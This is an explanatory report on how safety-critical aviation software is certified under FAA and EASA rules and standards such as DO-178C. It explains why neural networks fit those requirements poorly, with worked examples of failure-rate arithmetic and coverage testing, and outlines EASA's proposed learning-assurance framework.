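# Certifying machine learning in safety-critical autonomous systems: missing rules, assurance plans and the use of formal verification

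## How is a safety-critical system certified today?

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules that apply to it. Airlines may not carry passengers in a new type of airliner until it is certified, and cars and industrial machinery have their own safety rules. For aircraft, the regulator relies on evidence that engineers wrote down what each part must do, built it that way and checked the result. Manufacturers now want to add machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from example data instead of being programmed in this way. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, lists seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path as tasks that such models could do and conventional engineering cannot readily do. Regulators have not settled how a developer should show that such a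 model is safe, and most of the standards meant to fill the gap are still drafts.

### Rules, standards and plans

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set the rules that most of the world's airliner certification follows. Their *regulations* are binding, and for aircraft systems they mostly state the outcomes a design must achieve. The central US rule for large aeroplanes, § 25.1309, requires that any catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one. It contains no instructions for writing software. The FAA last amended § 25.1309 through the rulemaking *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which brought the US text as close to the European version as the agency thought possible.

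The instructions come from *industry standards*, which have no legal force of their own. Committees of engineers write the standards, and bodies such as RTCA in the United States, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International publish them. The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C.

A standard gains force when a regulator accepts it as a *means of compliance*, a method for showing that a rule is met. The FAA accepted DO-178C this way in its advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The circular is not a regulation, and developers may propose another method, but anyone who chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's matching document for Europe, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), requires an alternative to give an equivalent level of software safety and have EASA's approval. DO-178C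 is therefore legally voluntary but hard to avoid, because a developer who departs from it has to argue that the alternative is equivalent.

An *assurance plan* tells the regulator in advance what evidence a developer will produce and how. For software under DO-178C, this is the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification (PSAC). The developer uses it to describe the software and its assurance level, name the standards it will use, and set out the activities that will satisfy their objectives. A disagreement about evidence takes much less work to resolve at this stage than after the code is finished.

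The FAA also has ways to certify designs that the rule-writers did not foresee. It can issue *special conditions*, which are extra rules for one design with a novel feature, or settle a method of compliance with the applicant in an *issue paper*. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026) has dozens of examples. A side-stick in place of a control column needs special conditions on pilot forces, and an autopilot that performs emergency descents may need an issue paper. Novelty alone therefore does not prevent certification, but it does mean more negotiation.

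### How severity sets the level of rigour

Safety engineers begin with the harm a failure could do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular on § 25.1309, sorts failure conditions into five classes and gives each an allowable probability. The classes also determine the *assurance level* (often abbreviated DAL, for design or development assurance level), which runs from A to E and sets the rigour developers must apply. Rapita Systems, a vendor of software verification tools, counts the DO-178C objectives at each level.

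| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
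| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E | 0 |

The largest increase in objectives is from level D to level C, where the number more than doubles. A component's level depends on how it is used, not on its technology. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a system that detects which lamps are connected to an aircraft's electronics. The system needs level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting.

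The one-in-a-billion figure comes from dividing an overall accident goal among failure conditions. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, a failure condition exactly at this limit would have about a 6% chance of occurring during the fleet's life.

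Nobody can confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours by flying, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts break and combine the rates. They use independent backups so that several unlikely failures would have to happen together. The FAA treats the calculation as evidence, but not necessarily as enough. It also expects engineering judgment and a justification of the assumptions and data behind the calculation.

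The arithmetic works for parts that wear out or break at random, but not for design mistakes. A programming error has no failure rate in this sense, because every copy of the software does the same wrong thing every time the triggering conditions occur. Engineers can find such errors in simple equipment by testing it exhaustively. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because engineers cannot determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would require too many tests.

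Nobody measures whether safety-critical software meets its required failure rate. Regulators rely instead on *development assurance*, which EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) defines as planned and systematic actions to substantiate, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected their errors. The regulator judges the process as much as the product, and accepts that a sufficiently disciplined process leaves few enough dangerous errors behind. Satisfying all 71 objectives at level A does not demonstrate that software fails less than once in a billion hours.

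### How the standards fit together

Four standards divide the work for a large aeroplane.

SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the aircraft and its systems as a whole, including turning aircraft functions into system requirements. It also covers *validation*, which means determining that the requirements are correct and complete, and *verification*, which means checking that the implementation meets them. Validation is needed because even a perfectly verified system can be unsafe if its requirements were wrong.

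Engineers follow ARP4761A for the safety analysis. They start with a functional hazard assessment, which lists what could go wrong with each function and how bad it would be. They then examine whether a proposed design can meet the resulting targets, and check the design again once it is built. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the ARP4754B process provides the architecture for this analysis, which returns safety requirements and assurance levels. Each function receives a level, and each piece of hardware or software that implements it then receives its own, called the item development assurance level (IDAL).

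From that point, DO-178C covers software and DO-254 covers complex electronic hardware, such as custom chips. DO-178C sets objectives, lists activities that can satisfy them, and describes the evidence that they are satisfied. The objectives cover planning, development, verification, configuration management (knowing exactly which version of everything is in use), quality assurance and dealings with the regulator. DO-254 takes the same general approach to hardware design.

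Regulators sometimes accept a standard years after it is published. SAE released ARP4754B in December 2023, but the FAA circular that covers this level of development, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), recognises the previous edition, ARP4754A. The FAA has not replaced the circular, although it states in its 2026 issues list that the circular "addresses required aspects of ARP4754B". EASA names the new edition as the standard it currently recognises, but in a memorandum that is not formally adopted guidance. This modest revision of a familiar standard has been in this position for nearly three years, and a standard for an unfamiliar technology will probably not be accepted faster.

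### From hazard to approval: a stall warning

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Large aeroplanes therefore carry a system that measures this angle and warns the pilots, often by shaking the control column. The FAA uses stall warning to illustrate the scope of § 25.1309, which covers the warning system but not how the aeroplane itself behaves in a stall. The example below follows the usual steps but uses invented numbers.

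The safety team lists the ways the function can fail. The warning might sound when it should not, or it might be lost, with or without the crew knowing. Suppose the team classes the unnoticed loss as hazardous because it greatly reduces the safety margin. The target is then 10⁻⁷ per flight hour and the assurance level is B.

The designers propose two channels, each with its own sensor and computer, and each likely to break once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour). The main channel reports its own failures. The standby can fail silently, and mechanics test it every 500 hours, so a failure stays hidden for 250 hours on average. The chance that the standby is dead at any given moment is therefore about 10⁻⁵ × 250, or 0.0025. Multiplying by the main channel's failure rate gives the rate at which the crew lose the warning while believing they have a backup:

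0.0025 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour.

That is a quarter of the limit. If the team had classed the failure as catastrophic, the design would exceed the stricter limit of 10⁻⁹ by a factor of 25. A self-test before every five-hour flight would bring the result down to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, within that limit, by cutting the average time a failure stays hidden from 250 hours to 2.5. The applicant may have to add the self-test anyway, because § 25.1309 requires applicants to eliminate hidden failures of this kind as far as practical. If the safety case still depends on a scheduled check by mechanics, that check becomes mandatory maintenance.

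None of this covers the software. If both computers run the same program, one mistake can stop both channels at once, and the multiplication above no longer holds. The software developer therefore works to meet the 69 objectives of level B, starting with a PSAC that it discusses with the regulator.

A requirement might be that the column must shake within a tenth of a second when the aircraft is airborne and the angle exceeds a threshold. The developer breaks this into more detailed requirements and writes code that traces back to them. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, never from the code. They then measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code the tests ran. Code that no test reached suggests a missing test, a missing requirement, or unintended behavior in the program.

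This measure gets stricter as the level rises. For example, the code that shakes the column does so if the aircraft is airborne *and* the angle is too steep. At level C, one test with both conditions true is enough, because it runs every statement. At level B, testers add a case where the column should stay still. At level A, they must show that each condition alone can change the outcome, which takes three tests: both true, only the first true, and only the second true.

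Finally, the developer reports what it did, including any departures from the plan, in a Software Accomplishment Summary. The aircraft manufacturer combines this with the hardware evidence, the failure calculations and the results of ground and flight tests. The manufacturer is responsible for showing compliance throughout the process. The FAA reviews as much of the material as it chooses and, if satisfied, finds that the design complies, which allows the agency to certify it.

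### Terms for learned components

Every step of the stall-warning example traces back to a written requirement for the software. The parts of a *neural network* don't, which is the main reason it fits poorly with the standards. A network is a mathematical function built in layers. A typical layer computes y = max(0, Wx + b), which means it multiplies its input x by a set of numbers called weights (W), adds constants (b), and replaces negative results with zero. A large network has millions of weights, which an algorithm adjusts gradually during *training* to reduce the network's errors on example data. *Inference* is the use of the finished network on new inputs. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, training happens on powerful computers on the ground and inference on much more limited hardware in the aircraft. The FAA separates "learned" models, which developers freeze after training, from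 "learning" models, which keep changing in service, and its initial approvals will focus on learned models. A frozen network gives repeatable answers, so it can be tested, but a human reviewer still can't tell what its weights mean.

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system or a learned component is designed to work. Conventional equipment must similarly work across the aircraft's normal operating envelope and in expected turbulence, lightning and rain. A network that finds runways in camera images needs a more detailed description, which might include daylight, visibility above five kilometres, paved runways with standard markings, and a certain range of distances and approach angles. Developers need this list to decide what training data to collect, and their test results support claims about performance only under those conditions.

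An *assurance case*, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author starts with a main claim, such as "the runway detector is safe for advisory use in daylight", and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on a test result, an analysis or a design document. A good assurance case also records the reasons for doubt. DO-178C leaves the equivalent argument mostly unwritten. It lists objectives chosen to give enough confidence, and developers follow the list. Writing out the argument is more useful when no accepted list exists.

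*Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a model or program satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a defined set. A tester might try the stall-warning program at a thousand angles, whereas a proof could establish that the program commands a warning at every angle above the threshold. The proof covers only the property as written, so it would not reveal a wrong threshold in the requirement. Aviation already allows for such proofs in ordinary software through DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C on formal methods that the FAA recognises in its 2017 circular. Developers must use the supplement together with DO-178C, and explain in the PSAC how they will do so and which objectives their proofs will help to satisfy.

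## Which certification requirements can a neural network not meet?

Developers of a neural network can still plan the work, control versions and test the finished program, as DO-178C requires. They have difficulty meeting the objectives that depend on someone having designed the details.

Three reviews have examined this mismatch. In AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), engineers from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and other members of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute concluded that current guidance is "necessary but insufficient" for learned components. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021; AIR6988, or ER-022 in EUROCAE's edition) compared existing standards with typical machine-learning practice and outlined what a new standard would need. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this "Statement of Concerns" also found traditional methods insufficient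 on their own. One of its concerns is that even when a network works as intended, its outputs carry statistical uncertainty, which the conventional equipment around it has to allow for.

Luettig and colleagues tried to assemble certification evidence for ADIMA, their lamp-detection system. They concluded in 2024 that the standards need to change and that researchers have not yet invented some of the methods a new standard would require.

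### Requirements that exist only as data

DO-178C distinguishes high-level software requirements from low-level ones, which are detailed enough to code from. Developers may need to assure only the high-level requirements at level D, but they must assure both kinds from level C upwards.

A network can have high-level requirements. For example, a runway detector might have to find 98% of the runways in its operational design domain. Nobody writes the low-level requirements, because the training examples take their place. AVSI concluded that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, since it may be incomplete and nobody can guarantee that it represents all possible inputs. Some functions, such as recognising a pedestrian, may be impossible to specify fully.

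ADIMA, a system that identifies an LED's colour from the voltages it measures at a series of currents, shows how a carefully built dataset can still leave something out. Luettig and colleagues recorded 1,600 of these curves, measuring 20 LEDs of each of four colours 20 times. Their test data later turned out to include a different type of green LED, which behaved electrically like a blue one. A reviewer who read a written requirement about "green LEDs" might have asked which types it covered, but it is harder to notice that a type is missing from 1,600 curves.

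The replacement would be requirements that specify which conditions the data must include, in what proportions, and how accurate the labels must be. AVSI proposed minimum criteria of this kind, which require "representative" data but don't define how to measure representativeness. Luettig's team had the same problem four years later. They listed the conditions that might affect their curves, such as temperature and cable length, but had no accepted way to show that the list was complete.

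### Weights that trace to no requirement

Developers of conventional software trace each requirement to the code that implements it, which exposes forgotten requirements. They also trace the code back to the requirements, which exposes functions that nobody asked for.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation for the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, calls the traceability objectives "irrelevant" to neural networks. Neither the weights nor the lines of code that multiply them represent design choices that someone could trace to a requirement.

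Engineers can instead trace a model's history by recording which data, settings and software versions produced it. If a model misbehaves, they might use that record to find a batch of mislabelled images. The record doesn't show what a particular weight is for, so they can't use it to find surplus functions. Developers can also *prune* a network by deleting the weights that contribute least to its output, though this doesn't make the remaining weights any easier to trace. AVSI compares pruning to removing dead code, and notes that developers can often prune more than 90% of a network with little effect on performance.

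### Full coverage from a single test

Structural coverage is supposed to reveal code that the requirement-based tests missed. Suppose a developer replaces the stall-warning logic with a very small network. The warning should sound whenever the wing's angle, x, exceeds 15 degrees. The network has two units of the max(0, …) type, known as *ReLUs*, and the warning sounds when y is greater than 1:

h₁ = max(0, x − 14)

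h₂ = max(0, x − 20)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

A tester tries an angle of 10 degrees. Both units give zero, y is zero and the network correctly gives no warning. This one test runs every line, so statement coverage is 100%. Coverage would be 100% whatever the weights were, even in a network that never gives a warning.

This network does have a fault. It works correctly between 15 and 20 degrees, but above 20 degrees the second unit switches on, and y becomes (x − 14) − 2(x − 20), or 26 − x. At 25 degrees y has fallen to 1 and the warning stops when the pilots need it most. Training could produce such a network if the examples stopped at 23 degrees.

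In ordinary code, the same mistake would look something like "warn if the angle is above 15 *and* below 25". The level A measure, *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), requires a test in which the second condition alone changes the outcome, so the tester would have to try an angle of 25 degrees or more and would find the fault. In the network, the mistake is in the number −2, which no coverage tool examines.

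Branch-based coverage looks more promising for ReLUs, because each max(0, …) is a choice between "off" and "on", but it can still miss the fault. Tests at 10 and 22 degrees put each unit in both states, and a third test at 17 degrees turns on only the first unit. The network gives the right answer in all three. The remaining combination, with only the second unit on, is impossible because any angle above 20 degrees is also above 14. The tests therefore cover every achievable combination, but they miss the fault because the branches are at 14 and 20 degrees, where the formula for y changes, while the warning switches at 15 and 25. To be certain of finding the fault, the tester would have to check the formula across the whole range above 20 degrees, which amounts to a small proof.

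Even this incomplete check is impractical for larger networks. As *Efficient Test Data Generation for MC/DC with OCL and Search* (2024) explains, the number of possible combinations doubles with each added condition. For 300 ReLUs it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although many of these may be impossible. Networks can also use smooth functions such as tanh, which have no branches. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) therefore concludes that full MC/DC coverage is trivial for tanh and intractable for ReLU.

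Researchers have tried counting the neurons (a network's individual units) that tests activate instead of the lines of code they run. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly chosen inputs ran all of the code in every network tested but activated less than 34% of the neurons. Others have adapted MC/DC so that tests must show each neuron independently affecting each neuron in the next layer. According to *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), certifiers will probably find such measures easier to adopt because they resemble established ones.

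However, a measure that is hard to satisfy may still not be useful. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared test sets' scores on neuron coverage and several related measures with the number of faults each set revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. An adequate replacement would have to measure how well the tests cover the possible inputs, or use proof instead of coverage.

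### Unintended behaviour

DO-178C has no separate test for unintended behaviour, so developers infer its absence from traceability and coverage together. If every piece of code serves a requirement and the requirement-based tests have run all of it, the code is unlikely to behave in unintended ways. Neither traceability nor coverage supports this inference for a neural network.

Cofer describes a network that Boeing trained to avoid collisions. Analysts examined it with a formal verification tool and found that it always turned the aircraft away from another flying dangerously close in the same direction. However, it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

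Cofer divides the problem into three parts, each of which needs its own evidence. *Generalisation* concerns inputs that lie between the training examples. *Stability* concerns small disturbances around a training example, and *robustness* concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. Other authors use "robustness" for small disturbances too. One measure that AVSI describes is a constant K that limits how fast the output can change:

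|f(x + Δ) − f(x)| ≤ K‖Δ‖

Here f is the network and Δ is the change in its input. The stall-warning network satisfies this with K = 1, because changing the angle by one degree never changes y by more than one. The network is very stable but still gives no warning at 26 degrees, so evidence for one of Cofer's three parts can't replace evidence for the others.

Developers can also accept that they may have missed something and add a runtime monitor. AVSI considers this workable when conventional software can recognise an unsafe output. It is much harder for functions that only machine learning can perform, because conventional software may be unable to check the output.

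### Performance outside the training data

Testers of ordinary software try normal and abnormal inputs. They can read the code to see which values it handles the same way, so a few well-chosen values can represent a whole range. With a neural network, a few tested values may not represent the range, so developers must find another way to justify claims about untested inputs.

ADIMA's neural network classifier, which identifies the LED's colour, made no errors on its training and validation data. When Luettig and colleagues gave it data from motors and empty sockets, it was wrong every time, mostly with 100% reported confidence. On artificially aged LEDs, it was right 83.3% of the time. Neither its perfect score nor its reported confidence indicated these failures.

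The team responded by putting an *autoencoder* in front of the classifier. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and does so poorly when the input is unfamiliar. Its error was typically about 0.00006 for a healthy LED and 0.1 for an unknown device, so the two were easy to separate. Age was harder to judge. The autoencoder marked 14% of new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of aged ones as new. It also failed to flag the unusual green LED, whose curve looked like that of an ordinary blue one.

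Such a monitor reduces the problem, but developers still need a justified estimate of how often the network will be wrong on new inputs that resemble its training data. The European regulator includes this estimate in *learning assurance*, its proposed counterpart to development assurance.

### How much testing would be enough?

Developers could ignore the network's internals and measure how often it fails. A programming error has no failure rate of its own, but Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that failures occur unpredictably because the inputs arrive unpredictably.

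If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that the rate is no more than one per billion hours. The test must be long enough that software with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−T/10⁹) = 0.05, so T = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

That is three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example would fly 2% of those hours over its whole life. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developer then retrains the network to correct the fault, the count starts again, because the retrained network is a different network.

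*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) states that demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻ˣ per hour requires 3 × 10ˣ failure-free test hours for 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10ˣ for 99%. The table applies this rule to the limit for each severity of failure. Regulators set those limits for failures of aircraft functions, not for software alone, so the table shows only the rough scale of the testing needed.

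| Assurance level | Rate per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | Duration of the 95% test on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 125 days |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years |

Testing many copies at once does not save enough time when the reliability requirements are strictest. Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, testers would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

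Computers can replay recorded operational data much faster than real time, which shortens testing but does not reduce the number of inputs required. A camera system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so three billion hours correspond to about 10¹⁴ images, and someone has to know the right answer for each one. Consecutive images are also nearly identical, so a million of them provide far less evidence than a million independent tests.

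Ladkin sets out further conditions that operational records rarely meet. The past inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the future ones, and the records must include every failure, even those that other failures masked. There must also be no hidden influences. In one case he describes, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

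For a network in an aircraft, it is especially doubtful that future inputs will match past ones. Airlines add destinations, airports change their lighting and camera lenses get scratched. Rare dangers are also likely to be missing from the records. If a hazardous situation arises once in 100 million hours, there is a 90% chance that a record of 10 million hours contains no example of it.

Neither conventional software nor a neural network can pass a three-billion-hour test. Regulators accept evidence from the development process instead, but neural networks lack much of that evidence, and testing can't make up for its absence at levels A and B.

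### Differences between the trained model and the one on board

Testers can run finished conventional software on the computer it will use in service, but developers usually measure a neural network's accuracy on a different machine, before converting the network for the aircraft. The conversion may change the programming language, the arithmetic precision and the order of the calculations.

Luettig and colleagues trained ADIMA with Python tools and wrote a script to export the weights as data for a C program. The target was an older single-core processor with one megabyte of available memory. They first ran the exported version on a PC to find programming errors. They then ran it on the real hardware with live measurements, because the hardware's sensors were less accurate than the laboratory's. The integrated system passed all its tests.

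DO-178C covers the C program, but showing that the program matches its design does not show that it has kept the trained model's accuracy. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can't verify this for the software or hardware alone and must assess it after the model is integrated into the larger system. A fairly clear replacement is to document each conversion and compare both versions on the same inputs. This gap therefore looks the easiest to close with existing engineering methods. Rounding differences matter most near a decision threshold. In the stall-warning network, they could change the result only around 15 and 25 degrees.

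### Can regulators judge a frozen network by its behaviour?

Some developers think these concerns give too much weight to how a function works inside. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports on a business aviation conference panel where Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace described a trained network as frozen: "Same input, same output every time." Ford argued that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether it is a network or conventional software. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, compared training a network to tuning a filter mathematically and considered both legitimate ways to implement a function.

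Aviation has precedents for judging systems this way. Luettig and colleagues point to the European rules for landing in poor visibility, which allow an applicant to demonstrate approach performance with at least 46 successful approaches. However, 46 successes in a row show only that the failure rate is below about 5%, with 90% confidence.

The argument answers several of the objections. AVSI doubted that developers could trust even a frozen network to be repeatable. Ford is right that they can if the hardware is also repeatable, though Luettig's team warns that graphics processors can introduce small variations. Testing the deployed version also addresses most of the concern about conversion. Cofer notes that certification at level D already treats software largely as a black box, so traceable weights and structural coverage matter much less at that level.

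The argument also works at higher levels for networks with a few simple inputs. Five inputs with 100 possible values each give 10 billion combinations, and a computer that checks a million per second can test them all in under three hours. If the developer makes the system round every input in service to one of those values, the network will only receive combinations that have been tested.

Determinism does not answer the concerns about incomplete data, unintended behaviour and unfamiliar inputs when a network has too many possible inputs to check. The faulty stall-warning network is deterministic, and it fails to warn at 26 degrees every time. The number of possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels has more than 24,000 digits. Joby uses machine learning for GPS-free navigation, obstacle detection and terrain awareness because it performs better where visual recognition matters. Durand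 accepted that it is hard to prove that training data represents the whole operational domain, but considered the task manageable with rigour and documentation.

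## What has Europe's aviation regulator proposed, and what does it leave out?

A developer can't trace a neural network's weights to requirements, so EASA proposes to examine how the model learned instead. The developer can show that it gathered suitable data, trained the model in a controlled way and tested it across its operational design domain. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this a "standards-first" approach, because EASA wanted usable guidance before it approved any products. By December 2026 the agency had published draft rules and more than 500 pages of guidance, but none of this was binding.

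### What legal force do the documents have?

EASA's work follows its AI Roadmap, which the agency first published in 2020 and revised as version 2.0 in 2023. The current phase runs from 2024 to 2027, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide presentation by Waller, an EASA representative.

| Document | Date | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Roadmap 2.0 | May 2023 | Work plan | Sets no requirements |
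| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Machine learning at AI Levels 1 and 2 | Non-binding, but EASA can apply it to individual projects |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | General rules for data-driven AI at Levels 1 and 2 | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 |
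| Second NPA | Still to come in September 2026 | Applies the general rules to each aviation domain | Planned |

A concept paper shows developers what EASA is likely to expect before the agency has written any rules. In Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA calls its objectives usable but not definitive and warns that following them does not guarantee approval.

In Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a formal draft for public comment, EASA proposes "detailed specifications" for trustworthy AI. EASA can adopt specifications and acceptable means of compliance itself, but the European Commission has to adopt changes to binding regulations such as the one on initial airworthiness.

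The specifications are also generic. EASA still has to connect them to the rules for each kind of aviation activity, which the second proposal is meant to do. The terms of reference for the whole task, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, including those on aircraft design, drones, pilot licensing and air traffic control.

EASA based this rulemaking on Issue 02, so the first rules will probably lag behind its latest guidance. In Proposed Issue 03, EASA (2026) added *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, and *symbolic AI*, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules. EASA still listed the document as a proposed issue on its consultation page in early December 2026.

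### How does the AI Act drive this work?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers many industries and places its main safety requirements on "high-risk" systems. According to EASA's slides on the Act, these can include AI that serves as a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, such as aviation safety law. The requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2, concern risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

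The Act applies these requirements to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that the Commission must take the Section 2 requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore meet them through aviation rules, with EASA as its regulator. The phrase "take into account" leaves the Commission and EASA some freedom to adapt the requirements to aviation.

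Because of Article 108, EASA first drafts a general framework that addresses Section 2, then adapts the rules for the aviation domains that the article names, and then for others, such as aerodromes. The AI Act also helps explain why the framework covers subjects that airworthiness engineers don't usually handle. Waller links EASA's ethics objectives, which include avoiding unfair bias and the loss of human skills, to the Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight.

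### AI Levels

EASA classifies a system by how much authority it has relative to its users. The descriptions below draw on Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article about the NPA, and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03. The examples are invented.

| AI Level | Role of the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person perceive or understand a situation | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
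| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Suggests an airport for a diversion |
| 2A | Acts automatically towards the person's goal, under supervision | Taxis along a route that the pilot entered |
| 2B | Shares a goal with the person and works towards it jointly | Divides up the tasks with the pilot after an engine failure |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person can step in | Flies a drone whose remote supervisor responds to alerts |
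| 3B | Decides and acts without human involvement | Flies a drone that has no supervisor |

*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, also describes a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information but have no direct contact with the user and no link to a decision.

The AI Level measures a system's authority, while the separate assurance level measures how much harm a failure could do. A runway outline is Level 1A in any aircraft, but its assurance level depends on what happens if the pilots trust an outline drawn in the wrong place. EASA uses both measures to decide how much evidence to ask for.

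Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050.

### The four building blocks

EASA divides its framework into four building blocks. Developers start with the *trustworthiness analysis*, in which they describe what the system will do and who will use it, assign its AI Level, and assess safety, information security and ethics. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, they must complete this analysis in full for every system, but how thoroughly they must complete the other three blocks depends on the AI Level and the possible harm.

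*AI assurance* covers learning assurance, the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need, and the recording of data in service. The third block, *human factors*, includes *operational explainability*, which means giving users understandable, relevant and timely information about how the system reached its result. A pilot might need only an outline of the runway and a warning when the detector's confidence is low. An engineer investigating a missed runway might want a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the network. EASA stresses that having a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, alerts and a workable way to take over.

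The last block, *safety risk mitigation*, deals with the risk that remains when developers can't fully explain a model. They might add a runtime monitor that compares the detected runway with the airport's position in a database and removes the outline if the two disagree.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA defines learning assurance in almost the same words as development assurance, but applies them to errors in a data-driven learning process. The definition quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues adds that the model must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", generalise and be robust. It therefore allows a learned model to be wrong sometimes, and requires the developer to determine how often.

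Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to detailed design, and up the right side from tests of the parts to tests of the whole. EASA adds a second V for data and learning, which makes a W. The steps below apply the process to the runway detector from earlier. In the objective numbers, DM stands for data management and LM for learning management. The numbers come from Issue 02 and may differ in other issues.

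1. **Requirements.** The team writes requirements for the *machine learning constituent*, which is the trained model together with the processing of its inputs and outputs. It also defines the constituent's operational design domain, including details such as image brightness and dirt on the lens.
2. **Data.** The team collects and labels images, then divides them into separate sets for training, validation and testing. Under DM-07 and DM-08 it must define what counts as good data, including completeness and correct labels, and verify the images against that definition. Its evidence might include the number of images for each type of runway and a second person's check of the labels.
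3. **Preparation for training.** The team chooses performance metrics (LM-02), such as the share of runways missed. It identifies its training hardware and software, and must formally qualify them if it wants to use their reliability as evidence (LM-03). EASA prefers developers to rely on evidence about the finished model.
4. **Training and checking.** The team trains the model and measures it on independent data (LM-05). It gives a quantified limit on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs (LM-04), and tests the effects of noise and adverse conditions. It must also show that the checks are complete across the operational design domain (LM-16).
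5. **Conversion.** The team documents every change between the trained model and the version for the aircraft, and shows that the changes have not made the model worse (LM-06). It could run the same images through both versions and compare the results.
6. **Integration.** Engineers build the software and hardware under DO-178C and DO-254, and then test the detector as part of the whole system. If they later change the processor, they must work out which objectives to satisfy again.

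Most of this is disciplined engineering that a competent team could start today. It replaces two of the missing kinds of evidence. Data requirements take over part of the role of low-level requirements, and LM-06 covers the differences between the trained and installed models. The objectives on coverage and generalisation are harder.

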